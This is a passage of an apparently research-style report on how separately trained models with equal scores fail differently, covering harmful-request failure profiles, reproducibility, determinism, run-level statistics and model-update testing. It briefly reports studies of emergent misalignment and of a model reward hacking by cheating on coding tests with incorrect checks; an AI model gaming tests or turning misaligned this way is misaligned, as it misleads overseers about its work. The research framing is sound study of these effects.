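Separate runs have much in common. Their failure rates have a correlation of 0.811, whose square is 0.66, so one model's rates account for about two thirds of the variation in the other's. That share is 97% for two models from the same pretraining run and 61% for models trained on different data. Some prompts succeed against nearly every model and others against almost none.

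The prompts that made one model fail most often also made other models fail often. Chang and colleagues used half of a model's responses to find the tenth of prompts on which it failed most often, then used the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts. A model from a separate run on the same data failed on them 93% as often as the first model, and a model trained on different data failed 92% as often.

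However, the remaining differences between runs persist when the post-training changes, so they are not just luck. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and tried to find its partner from the same run by looking for the most similar failure profile. They found the right partner every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases.

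This goes beyond what Jordan found for image classifiers, whose errors on ordinary images looked like independent chance. But each run could still have its own arbitrary list of weak points, so a stable profile is not enough to establish a type of failure. Part of the prompt set contains 1,212 prompts that make 300 different requests and fall into 91 groups of similar prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run had the same group with the highest failure rate 67% of the time, compared with 27% for models from separate runs on the same data. When one group's failure rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of cases on a model from a separate run, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run.

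Separate runs can therefore differ in the kinds of prompt they handle worst, but much of the difference between them is in how they respond to particular combinations of group and request. Chang and colleagues isolated these responses by subtracting each model's average tendency to fail on each group and each request. The gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only the data then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. A list of the groups and requests a model handles badly would miss these differences.

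### Training again from the same seed

The three pretraining runs for each recipe had different seeds, so Chang and colleagues also tested whether models with the same seed would fail on the same prompts. They repeated one pretraining run twice on their own computers, with the original seed, data and starting weights. After post-training, the correlation among the original run and its two repeats averaged 0.844, slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data and far below the 0.985 for models from a single run.

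Retraining with the same seed did not reproduce the run because rounding still varied, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiments. In short tests on identical hardware, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of the full runs, the models retrained with the same seed were about 94% as far from the original as models with different seeds were from each other.

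Of two further runs, one shared only the starting weights with the original and the other shared only the data order. Sharing either made no detectable difference, with correlations of 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for runs that shared neither. The small advantage of a shared seed was also inconsistent. On harmless prompts, the repeated runs correlated less with each other and the original (0.819) than runs with different seeds did (0.851). Two models therefore seem to fail on the same prompts because they share a trained base model, not a seed. This test repeated only one of the 75 runs, so the exact figures could differ for others.

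The original and repeated runs also had nearly equal scores, which brings them close to the condition in this report's title. After the first 10,000 steps, each run's loss on held-out text stayed within about 0.01 of the average for the three original seeds. But Chang and colleagues did not measure barriers between the models, so the results support the claim that equally good models fail differently but do not establish that separate minima are the cause.

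### Could the judge explain the result?

The judge often missed refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, but Chang and colleagues reduced the estimate to 27.8% after checking a sample of its labels. Such mistakes could exaggerate the similarity between two models from one pretraining run, because the judge will tend to mislabel both models' responses if they are nearly the same.

To test this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labeled them. Their labels agreed with a κ of 0.65, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The correlation within a pretraining run exceeded the correlation between runs by 0.156 with the human labels and by 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same responses. The judge may therefore have enlarged the gap but did not create it. The estimate from human labels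 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, and covers only two base models.

### Why the pretraining run mattered more here than for BERT

Zhong and colleagues found that fine-tuning caused most of the variation between BERT models, while in Chang and colleagues' experiment a new post-training seed changed almost nothing. The results probably differ because the later seed controlled different things. Fine-tuning BERT for a new task adds a classifier with random starting weights, but Chang and colleagues added no new weights and changed only the order of the examples. Chang and colleagues also measured rates over 20 responses and corrected for noise, whereas Zhong and colleagues compared single answers, which can change when a model only slightly prefers one answer to another.

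Base models may also differ in ways that matter only after safety training. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues that compared branches of one pretraining run whose data differed in the last 1% of training. After identical post-training, the branches refused different requests. This is consistent with pretraining affecting which requests a model refuses, although the difference in this study came from a change in the data rather than from chance.

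It is unclear how well the result holds for larger models. The gap was 0.204 with 150 million weights, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with one billion, which is too little evidence for a trend. Current commercial models are much larger and go through more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out. Testing larger models would require several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and each of Madaan and colleagues' seven-billion-weight runs took about 15,000 GPU hours.

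### How often models fail

The data had a much larger effect on how often models failed than on which prompts they failed. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in average failure rates among the 150 models into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

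The intervals are wide, so the ranking of the data and the pretraining run is uncertain. Still, a developer who compares two data recipes using one model from each could easily reach the wrong conclusion. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the result reversed the order obtained from all six models per recipe.

The seed can also affect safety when users adapt a finished model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of harmless instructions. They used five seeds for each combination and tested the resulting models with 440 unsafe requests. In every combination, fine-tuning made the models fulfill more of these requests whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across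 the five seeds.

Part of that range may be noise. For a rate near 78% and 440 requests, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of about 2 points, so five equally harmful models would typically span 4 or 5 points by chance. The 9-point range is also the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues examined. They found that results varied even when they retested the same model, because the models choose their words partly at random. The models' scores are averages, so they don't show whether the five models failed on the same requests.

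### A case where the loss predicts the failure

Models with equal scores sometimes differ little in behavior. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether some fine-tuning runs can teach the narrow task equally well while leaving the model safer on other questions.

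In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They varied the learning rate schedule, including schedules that repeatedly raised the rate again, to push runs toward other solutions. Then they looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest advantage they found became small as they tested with more questions, which suggests that much of it was measurement noise.

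Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. They could not tell which because they did not measure barriers. They also compared only average alignment scores.

This result is compatible with the much larger differences between runs that Chang and colleagues found, because all the runs with different schedules started from the same trained model. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models from the same pretraining run also failed on nearly the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues found another sign that the starting model matters, which is that its internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions afterward. They did not repeat the pretraining, so we don't know whether a second base model trained on the same data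 would become misaligned on the same questions.

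## What can be reproduced when a model is trained again?

Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed, data and starting weights, and the new models still failed on different prompts. Whether this matters depends on what someone wants to reproduce. An engineer tracing a fault may need exactly the same weights. A company updating a product needs a new model that behaves like the old one. A researcher wants to know whether a finding about a training method holds when others use the method.

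Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that "reproducibility" can refer to any of these aims. They use "replicability" for the strictest one, which is getting exactly the same results from the same setup.

### Recreating identical weights

A seed fixes the starting weights and the data order, but it doesn't fix the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a common number format that keeps about seven significant digits:

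(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0
(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 0 + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

Rounding removes the small number in the first line. If these numbers were three parts of one weight's gradient, the order in which they were added could determine whether Adam moves the weight at all. With ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's first step would be zero for the first sum and 99% of a full step for the second. Real gradients are rarely this extreme, but training can amplify even very small differences.

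In a language model, much of the variation comes from the attention layers, where hundreds of processing units add their parts of the same gradient to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Qiang and colleagues repeated one such gradient calculation ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention. It was zero with deterministic software, which makes the units add their parts in a fixed order.

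*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports experiments that fixed every random choice in training. Repeated runs on a CPU gave identical predictions, but the weights of runs on a GPU diverged within 100 steps.

As in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, removing only some of the randomness does little to make training reproducible. Zhuang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with fixed seeds but ordinary GPU software, and pairs of models disagreed on 14.68% of the test images. With deterministic software and different seeds, they disagreed on 14.89%. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that developers should control either all sources of randomness or none.

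Even a deterministic machine repeats a result only if it receives the numbers in the same order. TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, add numbers in a fixed order, and fixing the random seed removed all variation in accuracy between training runs on them. Zhuang and colleagues put all 50,000 training images into one batch and changed only their order. This would not change the gradient in exact arithmetic, but the trained models made different predictions.

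### What determinism costs

Deterministic software is slower because processing units have to wait for each other, or because the software can't use its fastest routines. Zhuang and colleagues measured ten common image networks on three kinds of GPU, and deterministic training took 1.01 to 2.11 times as much GPU time as ordinary training. The largest slowdown was in a separate, small test network with large filters, where deterministic training took about 7.5 times as long on the oldest GPU.

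For current language models, Qiang and colleagues found that determinism reduced the speed of the attention gradient calculation by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program. *FoldAttention* (2026) gives a reduction of up to 25% for its successor, FlashAttention-4. The slowdown for a whole training run is smaller, because most other operations can be made deterministic with little loss of speed. Qiang and colleagues also reduced the waiting by reordering the units' work. This made the deterministic gradient calculation up to 1.28 times as fast and a whole transformer layer about 5% faster on average.

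A finished model can also give different answers to the same prompt, even when it always chooses the most probable token. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the GPU divides its sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that avoids this and produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B. The first version caused a slowdown of about 61.5%, which later work reduced to about 34%. Developers have since extended the method to reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers, so any variation in them changes its training data.

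Deterministic training can be worth these drawbacks because, if an engineer changes one part of a run, any difference in the result comes from that change. Kwok and colleagues relied on this when they changed a single weight.

### Recreating the same behavior

The easiest way to preserve a model's behavior is to keep a copy of its weights. Repeating the training run exactly produces the same model but takes much more compute, and it doesn't show how a model from another run of the same recipe would behave.

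One of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies got every swapped sentence wrong. If a hundred laboratories repeated that run exactly, they might conclude that the recipe always produces this failure, even though they had only reproduced one outcome a hundred times. A company that retrains on new data can't preserve the old outcome by repeating the run, because new data changes the gradients from the start.

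Researchers have to compare runs to find out which behaviors a training recipe reliably produces. Zhuang and colleagues compared accuracy on individual classes and groups of people, and found that it varied much more between runs than the overall score did. They concluded that randomness particularly affects underrepresented groups.

But small groups also have noisier scores. If errors are independent and equally common in every group, a group's standard deviation should be √(all items / items in the group) times the overall one. The last column below applies this formula, using the training-set proportions for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

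| Part of the test set | Standard deviation relative to the overall score's | Expected from group size alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most variable CIFAR-10 class | 4 times | 3.2 times |
| Most variable CIFAR-100 class | 23 times | 10 times |
| CelebA, accuracy on older people | 3.3 times | 2.1 times |
| CelebA, missed positives among men | 4.6 times | 4.2 times |

Group size explains much of the effect. The CIFAR figures are also the highest values among many classes, each estimated from ten runs, so we would expect them to exceed the formula's prediction. The results show that a group's measured accuracy is unstable, but not how much the models' true accuracy on the group differs.

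*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites a more extreme result from Pham and colleagues, who found that hardware and software effects alone could change overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and the accuracy of a single class by up to 52.4%. These are also maximums, so they don't measure how much a typical retraining would change accuracy.

### Why the run is the unit

A claim about a training method is a claim about the models it tends to produce. Testing one of those models on more questions gives a better estimate for that model but adds no evidence about the others.

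Suppose a method's runs differ in true accuracy with standard deviation τ, and a single answer has standard deviation s. If we train R runs and test each on n separate questions, the variance of the average score is

τ²/R + s²/(Rn).

Asking more questions reduces only the second term. With τ = 3 percentage points, four runs and 1,000 questions per run, the standard error is about 1.7 points if half the answers are correct. An analyst who treats the 4,000 answers as independent would report 0.8 points. Asking 100 times as many questions would lower the standard error from 1.7 to only 1.5 points, while training eight runs instead of four would lower it to 1.2. If the claim is only about one released model, τ doesn't matter and the analyst can treat the answers as the unit of analysis.

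In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) analyzed their results both ways. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by cheating. This caused emergent misalignment. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the misalignment, so they tested whether they could get the same protection by first training the model on documents that present cheating as acceptable. The models trained on the documents became more misaligned instead.

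The error bars in their main figure treat each evaluation sample as the unit, which can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they therefore reduced each run to one score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only the actual division gave a difference this large, so a permutation test gave p = 1/126, or about 0.008. This is the lowest value the test can give with so few runs.

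The four runs appear to start from a single model trained on the documents. If so, they repeat the reinforcement learning but not the document training, and a second model trained on the same documents could respond differently.

### When the seed matters more than the method

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. Their changes to the training data hardly affected accuracy, and they built five more datasets in search of an improvement. Then they trained one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 three times, changing only the seed:

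| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe. For example, a model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning scored 69.5, and one trained on the same number of random examples scored 69.0.

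Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation between runs as roughly twice the test-sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 between runs. But the 4.4 is a rough estimate from only three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

They also calculated how many runs they would need to detect a difference Δ between two methods 90% of the time:

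runs per method ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ]².

Their largest single-run effect was 6.3 points. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. They couldn't do that many runs in either case. One finding about the training recipe, a difference of 6.9 points, did hold up in a comparison of 15 separately trained models (p = 0.0008).

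The breakdown by type is more informative than the average. The run with seed 43 did badly on logic and often left out the final line that the scoring program looks for. In another comparison, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model labeled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change for the other answers. But some behaviors were stable. All three runs in the table reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

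### A stable average with an unstable part

The average can also be the stable part. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested a short phase of training on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary pretraining. Earlier researchers had suggested that this helps a model learn grammar. For one model with three billion weights, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three seeds with the extra phase and three without it:

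| Effect of the extra phase | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten general tests (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Loss when repeating an earlier list (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

If we treat each seed as one observation, the 95% interval for the average gain is about 1.5 to 2.1 points. For the grammar test, the interval is about −1.3 to 1.8, so three runs are enough to support a general benefit but not an effect on grammar. A researcher who had run only the third seed might have reported an improvement in grammar.

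Yamaguchi and colleagues think the extra phase mainly helps a model find information earlier in a text, but the effect on list repetition also changed sign with the seed. They acknowledge this and base their explanation on results from many combinations of model size and data, each trained only once. To judge whether a result was stable, they compared six saved versions from the same run, which shows how much the result fluctuates during training but not whether a new run would repeat it.

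### Which sources of randomness to vary

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues argued for varying several sources of randomness. For example, if the starting weights and the data order each contribute an independent standard deviation of one point, the average of ten runs that vary both has a standard error of √(2/10) ≈ 0.45 points. If all ten runs share the same starting weights, the effect of those weights does not average out, and the true standard error is √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 1.05 points, which the spread between the runs would not reveal.

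Summers and Dinneen showed that the contributions often don't add up this way. Jordan confirmed this for full-length training, but found that after only one pass through the data, varying a single source produced 25% to 40% less variance than varying all of them. The choice of source therefore matters more when training is short.

The stage of training a researcher repeats also matters. Five fine-tuning runs from one base model are five observations of the fine-tuning method but only one of the pretraining method. Sellam and colleagues' results on gender bias show the risk of relying on a single base model.

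The choice of training examples is another source of chance. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on five random samples from each of three text collections. Accuracy differed little between samples from the same collection, which supports their claim that the differences between collections were not due to chance in the sampling.

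### What a paper should report

A paper about a training method should give the number of runs at each stage, including any that failed or that the researchers left out. It should also list what varied between runs and what stayed fixed, including the hardware and software versions.

Readers need the result of every run, because a mean and standard deviation can hide how the scores are distributed. The three Greek runs have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4, but two runs scored about 76 and one did much worse. Jose and Stastny plot every run as a separate point. Researchers should also report each run's errors by failure type, with the number of test items in each category so that readers can judge the noise. If they publish each model's answers to individual items, other people can check categories that they did not consider.

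If repeating every experiment would take too much compute, researchers can repeat the one their conclusions depend on most, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. Pretraining their three-billion-weight model once took about 1,136 GPU hours.

Releasing the trained weights from every run, not just the best one, lets researchers run tests that nobody had thought of at the time. The later studies of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies needed the weights, as did Chang and colleagues' comparison of pretraining runs.

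## How should models be tested if equal scores can hide different failures?

The tests needed depend on whether the claim is about one model or a training method. A hospital installing a model will use one checkpoint, a single saved set of weights, so it needs stress tests on that exact checkpoint. Testing models from other runs of the same training method can help it decide what to test for, but can't show that its own checkpoint is safe. A laboratory recommending a training method has to train and test several models. A company that regularly retrains its product needs both kinds of evidence, because a newly trained model can fail where the old one did not, as Chang and colleagues found for harmful requests.

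### A testing protocol

Suppose a company trains a model to pick out complaints from customer messages and worries that it will misread negation. The company should first write down what the model must do, in a form that a test could prove false. D'Amour and colleagues call such a statement a "contract." The contract could be "the model is right on at least 90% of messages that contain a negation," since "the model understands negation" is too vague to test.

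The company then builds a test for each contract. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified test splits ordinary data into groups, such as messages with and without a negation, and scores each group separately. It needs no new data, but rare groups contain few items.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as messages from a new country.
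- A contrastive test changes one thing in an input and checks the effect on the output. For example, the model should respond differently to "The delivery arrived" and "The delivery did not arrive".

The number of items limits what a test can show. If a model gets all of n independently chosen items right, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such items is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 negated messages, this upper bound is 5.8%.

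To test the training procedure as well, the company needs several models with equal ordinary scores. It should decide in advance how close two scores must be to count as equal. If two equally accurate models are tested on n items, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(d/n). With d = 6%, the standard error is 0.77 percentage points for 1,000 items and 0.24 for 10,000, so only the larger test could confirm that the models' scores are within one percentage point of each other.

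Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) groups medical image classifiers that a statistical test cannot distinguish, and accuracy differed by up to 16% within one such group. The company should also choose the models and compare them on separate data, as *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) does for forecasting models. Otherwise a model could qualify by chance on the same items later used to compare its errors.

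The models should differ in whatever will change when the company retrains. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends varying the training data as well as the seeds or settings, for example by drawing a new random sample from the data for each run.

The company can now list each model's errors by type and look for types where the models differ. Jordan's variance estimator, applied to one type at a time, removes the part of the spread between models that comes from a small test. Sellam and colleagues developed the Multi-Bootstrap to compare two training procedures while accounting for chance in the pretraining runs, the fine-tuning runs and the test items together. It repeatedly resamples all three, and the spread of the recalculated results gives the uncertainty. The company should then confirm any suspicious failure type on new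 items.

### How many runs are enough?

If a type of failure appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in R independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^R. When p is 5%, it takes 59 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If none of R runs shows the failure, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/R).

The last column of the table shows how much computing time the runs would take for a language model with seven billion weights. Madaan and colleagues used 256 A100 processors for each run of that size, and 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds took about 60 hours. That comes to roughly 15,300 A100-hours per run.

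| Runs, all without the failure | Chance of catching a failure that affects 5% of runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 15,300 |
| 3 | 14% | 63% | 46,000 |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 153,000 |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 902,000 |

Three clean runs therefore provide very little evidence about a rare failure. Even after ten clean runs, a quarter of all runs could still have it, and if one of the ten fails, the true rate could be as high as 39%. The calculation also assumes that the test always detects a failing run. If it detects only 80% of them, the company needs 74 runs instead of 59.

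For example, 12 of the 100 BERT copies belonged to Juneja and colleagues' smaller cluster. At that rate, a team that trained five copies would have about a 53% chance of getting none from this cluster.

A few runs are more useful for estimating an average. Chang and colleagues found that using a single model's failure rate to estimate the rate for its data recipe gave a standard error of 3.44 points, and that using three base models reduced this to 1.99.

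### Cheaper substitutes

Testing a model takes far less compute than training it. Madaan and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks on one model in about 3.5 hours on eight processors, or 28 processor-hours. A second training run would have taken more than 500 times as much compute. Anyone with a finished checkpoint therefore usually has enough compute to stress-test it thoroughly.

Using fewer test items to compare models rarely makes sense. Madaan and colleagues tried a method that replaces a benchmark with 100 representative questions. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points to more than 2, so the short version would hide most real differences between runs.

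Repeating only the fine-tuning saves the cost of pretraining, but it would have missed most of the variation that Chang and colleagues found. It is a reasonable choice for a company that will keep its base model and repeat only the later stages of training.

Developers can also repeat only the end of pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion weights that had completed 90% of its training and finished the training three times, each time on different data. This takes the compute of about 1.2 full runs instead of three. The average over ten tests varied by only 0.1 points, although scores on one test of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. But these three models shared the early stage of training, when runs are most sensitive to small changes.

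Complete training runs can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, and the differences were still substantial when only the starting weights changed. The two experiments used different data and tests, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the shared early training.

Small models need little enough compute that researchers can repeat the whole process. Van der Wal and colleagues have released their repeated runs, which other researchers can test without training anything. Tests on small models can reveal that a recipe is unstable, but they can't rule out a failure in a larger model, because a small model may be too weak to show it. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiments, tests on the three-layer models would not have revealed the split between the six-layer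 ones.

### Testing again after retraining

When a company replaces a model with a more accurate one, some customers will get wrong answers to questions the old model got right. These are called negative flips. Suppose the company compares two models on 1,000 messages:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
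| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

If a new model corrects 50 of the old model's errors on a 1,000-item test but makes 30 new ones, accuracy can rise from 90% to 92%. The 30 new errors are called negative flips, and researchers report them in several ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide them by the total number of items, which gives 3%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also reports negative flips as a share of the new model's errors, which gives 37.5%.

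Sheng and Lu studied updates of open language models with seven to nine billion weights. When Qwen3-8B replaced Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy rose by 4 points. But when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model correctly chose the blue whale and the new one chose the howler monkey. In five such updates, each old model solved between 43 and 125 problems from a programming set, and each new model failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

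Some flips would occur even if the company retrained its model with the same method. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences went equally in both directions, replacing one with the other would cause 5.2% negative flips. To find out what an update has changed, the company should therefore compare the update's flips with those from retraining with the old method.

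It should also sort the flips by type. If 5% of messages contain a negation and both models handle negation about as well as everything else, we would expect one or two of the 30 flips to contain one. If 12 do, the new model probably has a new weakness.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically testing a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model version, prompts or documents change. *RAGFlip* (2026) tests another kind of change by measuring negative flips after developers replace a retriever, the program that finds documents for a language model to read. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model can keep a right answer but become easier to mislead with small changes to the input, so developers also need to repeat old stress tests.

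### Reducing negative flips

Yan and colleagues reduced flips with focal distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one. It adds this penalty to the loss:

Σ [α + β·1(old model right on xᵢ)] · D(new output on xᵢ, old output on xᵢ).

D measures the distance between the two models' outputs. The bracket equals α + β on training items the old model got right and α on the others, so the new model has the strongest reason to imitate the old one where it was right. Yan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by retraining the same kind of network:

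| Method | Error of the new model | Negative flips | Weights in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.3% | 6.4% | 12 million |
| More weight on items the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 12 million |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 12 million |
| Averaging many networks, old and new | 26.0% | 1.7% | 187 million |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the flips without making the new model larger. But the total error hardly changed, so the new model must share more of the old one's mistakes. About 92% of its errors were on images the old model also got wrong, compared with 79% after ordinary retraining. This makes an update predictable for users, but also makes any weakness in the old model more likely to persist.

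*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes another method, which blends the weights of the old and new models. We expect this to work only when the barrier between them is low, which is more likely if both started from the same pretrained model.

A company can also keep the old model and send it the questions the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this with 10% of the questions. In their clearest success, the method caught 29.4% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. In other cases, the gain was unclear or the company would have lost as many correct answers as it recovered. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning signal after seeing the results, and no signal worked best for every task and update.

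### Choosing among equal models

If several runs have the same ordinary score, a developer can keep the one that does best on the stress tests. Finding a good model this way takes far fewer runs than ruling out a rare failure. If half of all runs learn the right rule, at least one of five runs will learn it 97% of the time.

The developer may select a model that scored well by luck. Suppose ten models are all 80% accurate on a type of input, and the stress test has 200 items of equal difficulty. Each score then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84% on average, although it is no better than the others. The developer should therefore use one set of items to choose the model and another to measure the accuracy they report.

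Selecting the best model helps only if the models really differ. Selecting among Jordan's runs would have gained almost nothing on ordinary images, but the most robust of Le and Cao's models would probably stay ahead on new images of the same kind as those it was tested on.

New items of the same kind can't reveal whether the chosen model has a different weakness, so testers should keep some stress tests out of the selection. Selection also doesn't help when every run fails, as the BERT copies did on passive sentences.

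### Ensembles and disagreement alarms

A developer can average the outputs of several models instead of choosing one. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, this lowered both the error and the number of flips, but each prediction needed about 16 times as many weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that ensembles of 300-million-weight language models got most of their benefit even when the models differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data.

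An ensemble removes a failure only if most of its members don't share it. Suppose each model either always fails on negated messages or never does. If 30% of models fail, a majority vote of five independently trained models fails 16% of the time. If 60% fail, the vote fails 68% of the time, so the ensemble is worse than a single model.

Developers can also run several models and ask a person to check any input the models disagree on. This works well when only some runs have the failure. But if 95% of runs fail on negated messages, five models will all fail 77% of the time. When they all give the same wrong answer, no one will be asked to check it.

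Disagreement between models can also raise false alarms. Two of Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed on about a tenth of ordinary images, and a company might not have the staff to check that many. It could check disagreements only where a mistake would do serious harm, or require a larger disagreement among several models, but that would miss more errors.

### Training deliberately different models

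Random seeds may produce models that all rely on the same clue. Teney and colleagues therefore trained groups of models with a penalty for relying on the same features. For each input x, they calculated how a small change in every pixel would affect the model's output. This gives a gradient with respect to the input instead of the weights, and the penalty for two models is

cos²(∇ₓf₁(x), ∇ₓf₂(x)).

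The penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so a small change in the direction that most affects one model's output doesn't affect the other's. On its own, this penalty encouraged the models to rely on isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues added another penalty that kept the gradients close to the ways natural images vary.

They tested the method on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. During training, any one of the four was enough to determine the right answer. In each test, only one was informative. A normally trained model was 99.8% accurate when that picture was the digit, but close to 50%, the same as guessing, when it was any of the others. Simple ensembles failed too, because every member used the digit. They then trained eight models to differ from one another, with a further round of fine-tuning. The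 best model for each picture reached 99.7% for digits, 90.9% for house numbers, 81.4% for clothing and 67.4% for vehicles, close to the results of training directly on each kind of test.

The method also helped on medical images. Teney and colleagues trained 12 classifiers to detect tumors and tested them on images from other hospitals. The best classifier reached 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. NoisyStudent, another method in their comparison, reached 86.7%.

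These figures depend on identifying the best model, which the ordinary score doesn't do. Even among new hospitals, the model that did best on one hospital's images often wasn't the best on another's. But a small labeled sample from the right hospitals may be enough. Accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a 99.87% correlation with accuracy on the rest.

Teney and colleagues also discuss two methods from the same year, by Pagliardini and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, which train two models to disagree as much as possible on unfamiliar inputs. They expect neither method to do well on the collages, because two models can't cover a task with four possible clues. Adding models takes more memory, which in Teney and colleagues' own method grows in proportion to the number of models.

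### Data that separates the rules

If the developer already knows which rule the model should learn, adding training examples on which the rules give different answers is often simpler. In the two-weight model of birds and cars, a run that started with the background weight slightly larger than the shape weight kept it larger when only one picture in 1,000 was an exception. Raising the share of exceptions to 5% moves the shape weight minus the background weight from −0.1 to about 0.35 by the same stage of training, so the model classifies a bird in a street correctly. A run that started with the shape weight larger reaches the same rule.

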